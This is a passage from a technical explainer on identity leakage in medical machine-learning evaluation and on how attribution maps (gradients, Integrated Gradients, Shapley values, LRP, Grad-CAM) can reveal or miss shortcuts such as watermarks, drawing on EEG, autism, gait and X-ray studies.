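To test whether such a small shift is more than chance, they also shuffle the recordings between people, which removes both identity and disease, and repeat the entire label-shuffling procedure each time. With their settings, that meant training 300,000 models. A quick approximation often makes this unnecessary. If a model knows nothing, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

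$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{12\,n_{+}\,n_{-}}}$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of positive and negative test records and $n$ is their total. With 100 of each, this is 0.04, so a null distribution centred at 0.95 is about 11 standard deviations too high. The approximation is cautious and can miss weak effects. It missed the shift to 0.55, which the full test detected.

### When recognition is perfect

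*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo et al., 2021) used both checks on a data set in which every person was fully recognisable. The data set contains 1,600 hand movements from 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children, who reached for a bottle to move it, pour from it or pass it to someone. The two groups were similar in age, sex, IQ and height.

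A classifier trained to identify which child made each movement made no mistakes. Under a record-wise split, a classifier trained to detect autism also made no mistakes, even with only four children in the training data. Under a subject-wise split, its accuracy was at chance with 4 or 10 children, 0.61 with 20 and 0.75 with 39. One would expect this gradual rise from a model that learns about autism from each additional child.

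The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.17 for the record-wise split, so there was no evidence that this classifier had learned about autism. But the subject-wise accuracy of 0.75 was better than chance (p = 0.01), so the data did contain information about autism. If a classifier can reach an accuracy of 1.00 just by recognizing subjects, a real disease signal can't raise it further. A high p-value under a record-wise split is therefore a reason to distrust the accuracy, but the data may still contain information about the disease.

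Records from the same child can also mix during tuning, when researchers try several settings for a classifier and keep those that work best on part of the training data. When Cavallo and colleagues chose the settings with a record-wise split and then tested on a child the classifier had never seen, accuracy was only 0.58, not significantly better than chance. The final test kept the children separate, but the record-wise tuning had favoured settings that were good for recognising individual children. Tuning therefore needs a subject-wise split too.

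### Brain recordings

EEG studies are especially prone to identity leakage because researchers usually cut each recording into segments a few seconds long. A few minutes of recording from one person can become hundreds of segments, which a random split then distributes across both the training and test sets.

*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with two network designs from published studies that had mixed subjects in this way. One network had to detect Alzheimer's disease and the other epileptic seizures. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) made the same comparison for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children and Parkinson's disease in adults. The table adds the chronic-stress data that Lin and colleagues examined, where different teams produced the two scores.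 Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Task | People | Same people in training and test | People kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Epileptic seizures | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| ADHD | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Chronic stress | 17 | 90% (best of four splits) | 43–50% |

The drop was smallest for seizures. Each patient contributed segments with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient was not enough to determine the label. The network could still learn what a seizure looks like in a particular patient, or recognise test segments from a seizure that also appeared in the training data.

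For stress, the low scores came from three large pretrained models, which may have been unsuited to the task. Lin and colleagues also tried a simple classifier with hand-made features and four smaller networks trained from scratch. All five scored between 48% and 55% on new people. They found no usable sign of stress with any method, so most of the earlier 90% score probably came from identity.

Even when accuracy drops sharply, the data can still contain a real signal. In Aggul's ADHD data, the 61% came from a random forest, and a neural network reached 73% on new children. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 121 children. Methods using hand-crafted features lost more than 24 percentage points under a subject-wise split, while a compact network still reached 72.7% accuracy.

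The number of people limits the precision of such figures, and cutting recordings into more pieces does not improve it. Aggul had about 15,000 segments from the 121 children, but the 95% interval for the best network ran from 66% to 80%. Treating the segments as independent would have given an interval that extended less than one percentage point on either side of the estimate. A report that counts only segments can therefore make its results look much more certain than they are.

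Brookshire and colleagues also checked 63 studies that used deep learning to detect disorders from EEG. Only 17 clearly kept training and test subjects separate. All of them appeared in 2018 or later, after Saeb and colleagues published their warning.

### The dispute about underfitting

Not everyone accepted that a subject-wise split gives the truer score. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents three opposing or partly opposing views, in separate comments by Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who had reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, and a reply from that team.

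Little argued that the low subject-wise scores might come from underfitting, where a model fails to learn a pattern that it could have learned from better data. People differ a great deal, so only one participant may have a certain form of a disease. Removing that person from the training data removes everything the model could have learned about that form. The model then fails on that person, and the researchers may blame identity leakage when the cause is a shortage of examples.

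He also objected to splitting by person on statistical grounds. The usual theory of such tests assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. He examined one feature in a Parkinson's voice data set and found that its distribution differed from person to person, so splitting by person breaks that assumption. He found almost no correlation between successive records of the same person, so he saw no dependence that would justify keeping them together. He recommended trying both splits and, if their results differ, finding and removing the cause.

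Saeb and colleagues replied that new patients are also missing from the training data, so a test that leaves people out matches what happens in a clinic. They wrote that with a record-wise split and a small group, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Varoquaux agreed that the intended use should determine the split. A model meant for new people should be judged by its average error over people outside the training data, and one meant to follow people already in that data by its average error over their future records. Little's theory applies to new records from the same mixture of people, and the disagreement is largely about whether that is the right target.

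Chaibub Neto and colleagues tested Little's own model of the data. They simulated records that were independent given the person, with averages that differed between people and no effect of disease. A record-wise split gave an AUC of 0.89, although the true value for new people was 0.5. The permutation test exposed the inflated score, since 47% of the label shuffles gave an AUC at least as high. Underfitting also can't explain the mPower voice result, because although it can lower a subject-wise score, it can't enable a model to predict shuffled labels with an AUC of 0.95.

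Little was partly right, because a poor subject-wise score from a small study may underestimate what a larger study would achieve. Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw signs of underfitting in the tapding data with 22 people, and the autism classifier needed more than 10 children in its training data before it worked at all on a new child. But the remedy is to recruit more people, because a record-wise score does not estimate that future performance either. Varoquaux added that leaving out one person at a time makes the estimate fragile, and recommended repeated splits with test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

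### Limits of the two checks

The permutation test shuffles each subject's labels as a block, so it requires one label per subject. This rules out epilepsy patients whose recordings include segments with and without seizures. In the stress data, 3 of the 17 people had recordings with both labels, so the published test could cover only the other 14. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that restricted forms of shuffling might handle such cases, but they left this for later work. A subject-wise split is still possible in all these cases.

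Very small groups also limit how low the p-value can go. With four cases and four controls, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels. Swapping all the case and control labels doesn't change the score of a model that treats the two classes alike, so the real labels always tie with the swapped ones. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/70, or about 0.03, however strong the disease signal is.

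Neither splitting the data by subject nor shuffling the labels rules out that a model relies on a personal trait that correlates with the label across the cohort. Little gives the example of a study in which all the healthy people are younger than the patients, so a model could succeed by recognising age. He worries that readers would trust such a result precisely because the researchers had split the data by subject.

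The permutation test would also miss an age difference between the groups. Shuffling breaks the link between age and the label, so a model that relies on age does better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, which looks like evidence that it learned the disease. This is why Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched the mPower participants by age. In the Alzheimer's data of Brookshire and colleagues, the patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group. The network scored no better than chance on new people, so the age difference did not visibly inflate its accuracy. If the network had scored 70%, neither check could have shown whether it was detecting Alzheimer's disease or age.

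Researchers can match the groups, as Cavallo and colleagues did, or build a test set in which the trait and the label are unrelated. Varoquaux describes a study that predicted people's ages from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement changes the images, so the researchers also tested their model on a subset of people whose age and movement were uncorrelated. They could do this only because they suspected that movement was a confound and had measured it.

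## Computing and reading attribution maps

In Varoquaux's brain-scan example, the researchers could test for head movement because they already suspected it. An attribution map, usually drawn as a heatmap, can suggest what to test when nobody has a suspicion yet. Attribution methods define a contribution to the output differently, so they can produce different maps for the same model and X-ray.

A model with two inputs is enough to show the differences. Suppose that an X-ray either has a hospital's watermark (*w* = 1) or doesn't (*w* = 0), and either shows a lesion (*l* = 1) or doesn't (*l* = 0). The model's output is

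$$f(w,l) = 1 - (1-w)(1-l).$$

Suppose a model outputs 1 (a diagnosis) if an X-ray contains a lesion, a watermark, or both, and 0 if it contains neither. The lesion is the intended signal and the watermark is a shortcut. The X-ray to explain has both.

### Input gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed attribution maps for image networks from the gradient of a class score. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass computes the gradient for all the pixels.

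In the example, the gradient is 1 − *l* for the watermark and 1 − *w* for the lesion. Both are zero when the X-ray has a watermark and a lesion, so the map is blank. The output is already at its maximum, and a small change to either cue alone doesn't affect it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this weakness with a small network that behaves the same way. Multiplying each gradient by the input value, a common variant, doesn't help because the product is still zero.

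A gradient map shows where small changes to the input would affect the output, but those parts of the input may not be what produced it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined networks that played the video game Breakout and found larger gradients around the ball than on it. Their explanation is that the peaks marked where the ball would have to be to change the network's prediction most.

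The map also depends on which output the researcher chooses. A classifier usually computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. If a watermark raises the scores for "pneumonia" and "healthy" by the same amount, it can stand out on a map of the pneumonia score without changing the probability of pneumonia. Explaining the difference between the two scores avoids this. Explaining the probability works poorly when it is close to 1, because it then hardly responds to small changes.

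Gradient maps of photographs also tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026), so a few bright pixels are weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat outputs. The method starts from a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line to the real input *x* and adds up the gradients along the way:

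$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *i* is the feature, such as a pixel, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The numbers always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Take the baseline (0, 0), an X-ray with neither cue. The points on the line to (1, 1) are (*α*, *α*), where the gradient for the watermark is 1 − *α*. Its attribution is therefore

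$$(1-0)\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5.$$

The lesion also gets 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the output of 1. For a real network, software approximates the integral from the gradients at 20 to 300 points. Completeness provides a check, because if the attributions add up to a value far from *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, the software used too few points.

Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the output for the X-ray being explained and the output for a baseline, so a different baseline can give a different map. If the baseline is (0, 1), an X-ray with a lesion but no watermark, the output is already 1. Adding the watermark doesn't change it, so both cues get zero attribution. This correctly measures what the watermark added for a patient with a lesion.

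With a black baseline, *x* − *x′* is zero for every black pixel, so the pixel's attribution is zero however much the network depends on it. If one hospital covers patients' names with a black bar, the network could use the bar as a shortcut, and the map would not show it. Shrikumar and colleagues, whose method also needs a reference input, suggest comparing against several references in some cases.

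The straight-line path is another choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. A path that adds the watermark before the lesion assigns 1 to the watermark and 0 to the lesion, and the opposite order reverses the numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line on grounds of symmetry, meaning that two features that play the same role and have the same values should get the same credit.

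They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only path method with this property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms. These proofs are about how to divide credit among the inputs, and don't guarantee that a person can tell from the map how the model will treat a different X-ray.

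### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on them. The features are the players, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

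$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all features. This is the same as adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes when it joins. In the example, there are two orders. Whichever cue joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5.

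Integrated Gradients gave the same result as Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

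Computing exact Shapley values is rarely possible for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and adding them one at a time in a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the model. Researchers can sample a few orders or treat whole regions as single features, but both choices affect the map.

For shortcuts, the most important choice is how to define a feature's absence. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes three common ways to fill in the missing values: draw them at random from the data, draw them from cases that match the known features, or generate them from a causal model. The second gives conditional Shapley values, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes as standard.

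Conditional values can hide a shortcut. Suppose a model uses only the watermark, so *f* = *w*, and half of the X-rays in the data have both a lesion and a watermark while the rest have neither. Before either feature is known, the expected output is 0.5. Learning that there is a lesion raises it to 1, because a lesion always comes with a watermark. The lesion and the watermark therefore get 0.25 each, although the model doesn't use the lesion. If the missing values are random draws instead, the watermark gets 0.5 and the lesion gets 0.

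In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same effect with real data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero values to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature.

The title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) sums up the choice. Conditional values show how informative a feature is about the output, given the correlations in the data. An auditor looking for shortcuts usually needs to know what the model itself responds to, which is a reason to replace missing values without regard to those correlations. However, these replacements create unusual inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that a network's behaviour on them could distort the map. But one of the unusual inputs in the example,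 an X-ray with a watermark and no lesion, is the case that exposes the shortcut.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each neuron divides the amount it receives, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed into it. In the basic rule, as Lapuschkin and colleagues give it,

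$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where *R* is relevance and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron *i* contributed to the activation of neuron *j*. The rule keeps the total constant from layer to layer, so the numbers on the input add up to the output, apart from any share that goes to constants inside the network.

Researchers often replace the basic rule with others that keep the same total. Suppose that a neuron has a relevance of 2 and that its two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to its activation. Four rules divide the relevance as follows:

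| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: in proportion to the contributions | 3 | −1 |
| Positive contributions only (α = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Positive and negative separately (α = 2, β = −1) | 4 | −2 |
| Flat: equal shares | 1 | 1 |

The parameters *α* and *β* set how much relevance goes to the inputs that excited the neuron and how much goes to those that inhibited it. With the second rule, evidence against a class disappears from the map. The flat rule ignores how much each input contributed, so it blurs the map.

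An LRP map describes how a particular network arrived at its output, and networks can reach the same output in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input may therefore get different maps. The watermark example can show this. Consider the networks

$$A = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-w-l), \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(w+l) - \text{ReLU}(w+l-1)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Their outputs are equal whenever *w* and *l* lie between 0 and 1, and they match *f* on all four kinds of X-ray. On the X-ray with both cues, the hidden neuron in *A* is off, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and the cues get nothing. In *B*, the rule with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0 sends all the relevance through the first neuron, which gives each cue 0.5.

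Whether this is a defect depends on what the map is for. An engineer may want to know how a particular network works internally, but an auditor who wants to know which cue changes the diagnosis should get the same answer for *A* and *B*. Shrikumar and colleagues also point out that the original LRP rules, without adjustments for numerical stability, are equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, up to a scaling factor, so they have the same problem with flat outputs.

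### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, shows which regions of an image support a chosen class. It works on a convolutional layer, where the network stores its results as a stack of small grids called feature maps. One feature map might respond to printed letters and another to cloudy areas of lung. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map *k* at position (*i*, *j*), $y^c$ is the score for class *c* and *Z* is the number of positions, then

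$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha^c_k$ is the average gradient for one feature map. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to 0. If the letter map has a value of 4 in one corner and a weight of 0.5, and a map of healthy lung tissue has a value of 3 in the chest and a weight of −1, the sum is 2 in the corner and −3 in the chest. Grad-CAM changes the −3 to 0, so the evidence against disease disappears.

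Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to keep only the regions that raise the chosen class's score. Without this step, the map sometimes covered more than the chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map highlights whichever animal is chosen. An auditor should therefore compute maps for both "ill" and "healthy", in case the shortcut raises the "healthy" score.

The choice of layer affects how detailed the map is. Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, which in two common networks has a grid of only 14 by 14 cells. Each cell spans 16 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide image. Such a map can highlight the corner of an X-ray, but it may not show whether the network used a metal token there or the edge of the shoulder beside it.

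### Which inputs to explain

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both gave the watermark half of the credit. Deleting the watermark from the X-ray leaves the output at 1 because the lesion is still there, so this test misses the model's reliance on the watermark. That reliance causes a false alarm when a healthy patient's X-ray has the watermark, because the output is also 1.

Models that behave quite differently can also have the same map. All three models below output 1 when both cues are present, and Integrated Gradients gives each cue 0.5 in all three.

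| Model | Lesion and watermark | After deleting the watermark | Healthy, with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough: 1 − (1−*w*)(1−*l*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each cue adds half: (*w* + *l*)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both cues are necessary: *wl* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When an X-ray contains both cues, deleting the watermark has no effect on the first model, even though that model always gives a false alarm for a watermark alone. Deletion has the largest effect on the third model, which never gives a false alarm for a watermark alone. An auditor who tested only X-rays with both cues would therefore rank the models' danger in reverse order.

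The solution is to explain inputs in which the suspected shortcut and the intended signal disagree. For a healthy X-ray with a watermark, all three methods point to the watermark as the feature behind the first model's output. The gradient is 1 for the watermark and 0 for the lesion, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives the same values, and deleting the watermark lowers the output from 1 to 0.

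Healthy X-rays with the watermark may be rare in the data, since a shortcut usually accompanies the label. False positives are a good place to look for them, because something other than the disease must have raised their scores. If the data contain none, researchers can sometimes make them by pasting the watermark onto healthy X-rays.

### The horse and the watermark

The best-known use of an attribution map to find a shortcut involved PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) adapted LRP to Fisher vector classifiers, an older type of image model, and compared one with a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues described the case again in 2019 and named it Clever Hans.

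The Fisher vector classifier summarised the edge patterns in small patches of a photograph and passed the summary to a linear model. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that it did almost as well as the neural network on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% against 81.60% (average precision is highest when every horse photograph ranks above all the others). Across all 20 classes, it scored 59.99% and the network scored 72.12%, so horses looked like one of the older model's strengths.

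The network's LRP map had its highest values on the horse and rider, while the classifier's had them on a small copyright watermark in the lower left corner of the photograph. The researchers then found similar watermarks in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The benchmark had been in use for almost a decade without anyone reporting them.

They tested the suspicion by editing photographs. When they removed the watermark from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. The high values in the corner of the attribution map disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's prediction did not change. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier labelled the image as a horse only after they added the watermark.

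The car has the shortcut but not the intended signal, which is the kind of input the two-cue example calls for. It is also stronger evidence than the map, because *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that attribution maps highlight watermarks even when the watermarks carry no information about the class.

Four fifths of the horse photographs had no watermark, so the classifier can't have relied on it for all horses, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that it was the main feature the classifier used. Many of the photographs without a watermark came from riding competitions, and the maps for these highlighted hurdles. The high score on horses probably came from several shortcuts together.

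To compare the use of context across whole classes, the team computed a ratio for each photograph:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box}}{\text{average positive relevance per pixel inside it}}$$

The averages cover only pixels with positive relevance, and people drew the boxes around the objects. A high ratio means much of the evidence came from the surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had a high ratio for boats because it relied on water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The network's ratios were mostly much lower, though it also used the surroundings for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together.

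The comparison is not entirely even, because the team used different LRP rules for the two models. For the Fisher vector classifier, they passed relevance down to the pixels with the flat rule, which spreads it evenly over each patch and can push some of it outside the box. They used a sharper rule for the network. The difference in rules can't explain the effect of the edits, which don't depend on LRP.

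Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why only the older model relied on the watermark. The older model summarised several areas of each photograph separately, so its linear classifier could give the bottom of the picture its own weights. The network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet collection, which includes zebras and a type of horse, so the watermark may have been less useful to it.

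### Recognising people by how they walk

Identity is harder to recognise on an attribution map than a watermark because it has no obvious place in a recording. One way to find where it might be is to train a model to recognise people and then explain that model's predictions. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) did this for walking.

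The researchers recorded 57 healthy young adults, each of whom walked barefoot along a 10-metre path 20 times in one session. Infrared cameras tracked markers on the body, from which the team calculated joint angles. Plates in the floor measured the vertical, front-to-back and sideways forces of each foot. The team stretched or compressed every curve to 101 time points, so that each point marked roughly the same moment of the stride for everyone.

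The models had to identify which of the 57 people had produced a recording. Each person's 20 walks were spread over the training, tuning and test data. This record-wise split is appropriate here because the task is to recognise people whose walks are in the training data. A convolutional network using only the floor forces identified the person in 99.1% of the test walks, compared with under 2% for guessing. A linear classifier reached 100%.

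Horst and colleagues then used LRP to trace the score for the correct person back to each variable at each time point. The maps differed from person to person:

| Person | Where the map had its highest values |
|---|---|
| Subject 6 | Straightening of both ankles late in the stance phase (while the foot is on the ground), and bending of the right knee and hip as the foot lands |
| Subject 21 | Sideways force, about 10% of the way through the stride |
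| Subject 28 | Vertical force, about 90% of the way through the stride |
| Subjects 55 and 57 | Vertical force, about 10% of the way through the stance phase |
| Subject 37 | Bending of the ankles while the foot is in the air |

An average map over all 57 people would blur these differences. The location of a high value also explains only part of how the network identifies people. The network could tell subjects 55 and 57 apart even though the same moment and the same force mattered for both, so it must also have used the size or shape of their curves.

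Most of the models highlighted similar features for a given person, but some maps were much less stable than others. Horst and colleagues measured how much the relevance values varied across a person's 20 walks, relative to the size of those values. The variation was 0.30 for the convolutional network and 4.31 for a simple linear network, which still identified 95.4% of walks correctly. A model can therefore be accurate even when its maps are too unstable to interpret one at a time.

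Horst and colleagues suggest that the maps could help clinicians adapt treatment to a patient or notice early signs of a problem. They did not test this, because all of their participants were healthy. They also recorded each person in a single session, so some of the differences between people may have come from conditions that day, such as the exact position of the markers.

In *Individuality decoded by running patterns*, Hoitz, von Tscharner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise 50 runners from one day's recordings and tested it on recordings made eight weeks later. It identified the runner correctly for 96.1% of the later strides, so most of the identity signal lasted, at least for running. LRP assigned more relevance to sideways and twisting movements than to the forward bending of the hip and knee, and more to the first 30% of the stance phase than to the rest.

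A variable can carry information about identity even if its value on such a map is low. Horst and colleagues also trained models on only the forward and backward bending of the hips, knees and ankles, and their convolutional network still recognised 92.0% of walks. Walking and running may differ, but a model can also leave an informative variable unused when others work better.

### Comparing an identity map with a diagnostic map

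In *Interpretable deep learning for the remote characterisation of ambulation in multiple sclerosis*, Creagh, Lipsmeier and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect multiple sclerosis from phone motion-sensor data recorded during two-minute walks, and used LRP to explain the predictions. They interpreted the maps as showing that walking speed, step rhythm and disturbances in the signal separated patients from healthy people. Some of these features could also help identify a person. However, their maps can't be compared point by point with those of Horst and colleagues, because the people and sensors were different.

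A useful comparison needs both maps for the same records. Auditors could make one as follows:

1. Take the diagnostic model under suspicion and train a second model of the same design, on the same kind of input, to recognise the people.
2. Choose records that neither model saw in training. The identity model must have seen other records of the same people, preferably from another day.
3. Explain both models with the same method, baseline and propagation rule. Use the score for the correct person in one and the score for the disease in the other.
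4. Ignore the signs, scale each map so that its values add up to 1, and average over several records of each person.
5. Measure the overlap.

If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scaled values of the two maps for feature *i*, a simple measure is

$$O = \sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)$$

which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with nothing in common. Suppose that the identity map has 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in four parts of the stride, and the diagnostic map has 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The overlap is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. This sounds high, but a completely flat diagnostic map, with 0.25 in each part, would also have an overlap of 0.8.

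The overlap figure therefore needs reference values. If the diagnostic model came from a record-wise split, auditors can get one by using the permutation test of Chaibub Neto and colleagues. They train further models on labels shuffled between people, and these models can do well mainly by recognising individuals. The overlap between their maps and the identity map shows what to expect from a model that depends on identity. For a lower reference, auditors can use a task in which identity doesn't reveal the label, such as telling slow walking from fast when everyone has done both.

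Because people's identity maps differ, it also helps to compare diagnostic and identity maps person by person. A diagnostic map for Anna's records that looks much more like her own identity map than like other people's is more specific evidence than a high average overlap. The model may be identifying Anna if her other records were in the training set; otherwise, it may be using a personal trait that happens to accompany the disease.

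Even then, the overlap is only suggestive, because disease and identity can affect the same part of a movement. Suppose a disease weakens the push of the foot off the ground, and healthy people also differ in how they push off. The maps for a good diagnostic model and an identity model would both have high values at the push-off. One model might use the strength of the push and the other its timing, but the maps would not show this difference. An unusual peak in Anna's recording could also receive high values in any model's map, as watermarks do in photographs.

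A low overlap doesn't rule out identity leakage either. The identity model has to tell every person from every other, while a diagnostic model that exploits identity only has to sort them into two groups, and may use different features to do it. Many features usually carry identity information. In Hoitz and colleagues' study, this information extended well beyond the brightest parts of the map. When they kept only the 200 most relevant of their 1,200 variables and set the rest to zero, the network still matched 72% of strides to the right person, but it needed all 1,200 to reach 96%.

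## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts planted on purpose

The horse photographs show that an attribution map can lead researchers to a shortcut, but nobody knew beforehand what the classifier had learned, so they can't be used to measure how often maps miss a shortcut or point to one the model doesn't use. Researchers can measure both kinds of error with a planted shortcut. They add a cue, such as a printed tag, to the training images of one class, train a model and check that it depends on the tag. Then they compute explanations and look for the tag. They also explain a model that doesn't depend on the tag, because a method that highlights the tag for both models can't distinguish them.

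### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The model had to sort the hand X-rays into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. The researchers planted a cue in one class, such as the pre-puberty hands. The cue was a small tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

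A model may ignore a planted cue, so they measured its dependence with a spurious score. If *j* is the class that contains the cue in training, the score is

$$P\big(\text{prediction with the cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without the cue} \neq j\big).$$

If a model assigns 1,000 untagged hands to other stages, and 900 of them switch to pre-puberty when the experimenters add the tag, its spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a planted cue, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The results therefore cover only models that depend on a cue almost completely or almost not at all. A model whose prediction switches on 40% of images could also do harm in a hospital, but this test doesn't show whether an explanation would expose its dependence on the cue.

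### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

To compare attribution maps, the team used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- Known cue: the spurious model's maps for images with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
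- Unknown cue: the spurious model's maps against the normal model's, for images without the cue. This imitates an auditor who has never heard of the cue and looks at ordinary images. A high value is bad, because the two models look alike.
- False alarm: the spurious model's maps against the normal model's, for images with the cue. A high value is bad here too. A variant compares the normal model's maps with the ideal map that marks only the cue.

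The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

| Cue and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
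| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal model against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it, only somewhat less clearly, when the model did not. For the plain gradient, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the spurious model and 0.56 for the normal one. On the dog photographs, it was 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one, so the gradient marked the tag more clearly for the model that ignored it. None of the methods marked the blur reliably.

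The unknown-cue values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. Yet three of the four methods had values below 0.4 for the tag, which by their definition means the two models' maps looked quite different. The differences may have nothing to do with the tag, since two normal models with different random starting weights can also have different maps. Comparing normal models with each other would have shown how much difference to expect.

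The team also tested concept scores, which measure how sensitive a class is to a concept the user names. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, the scores revealed the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. They produced fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal models.

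Rankings of training examples could even make a model that relied on the cue look sounder, because a larger share of its top-ranked examples belonged to the correct class. To find the problem, a user would have to start with a tagged X-ray and notice that the top-ranked examples also had tags.

### What 200 users concluded

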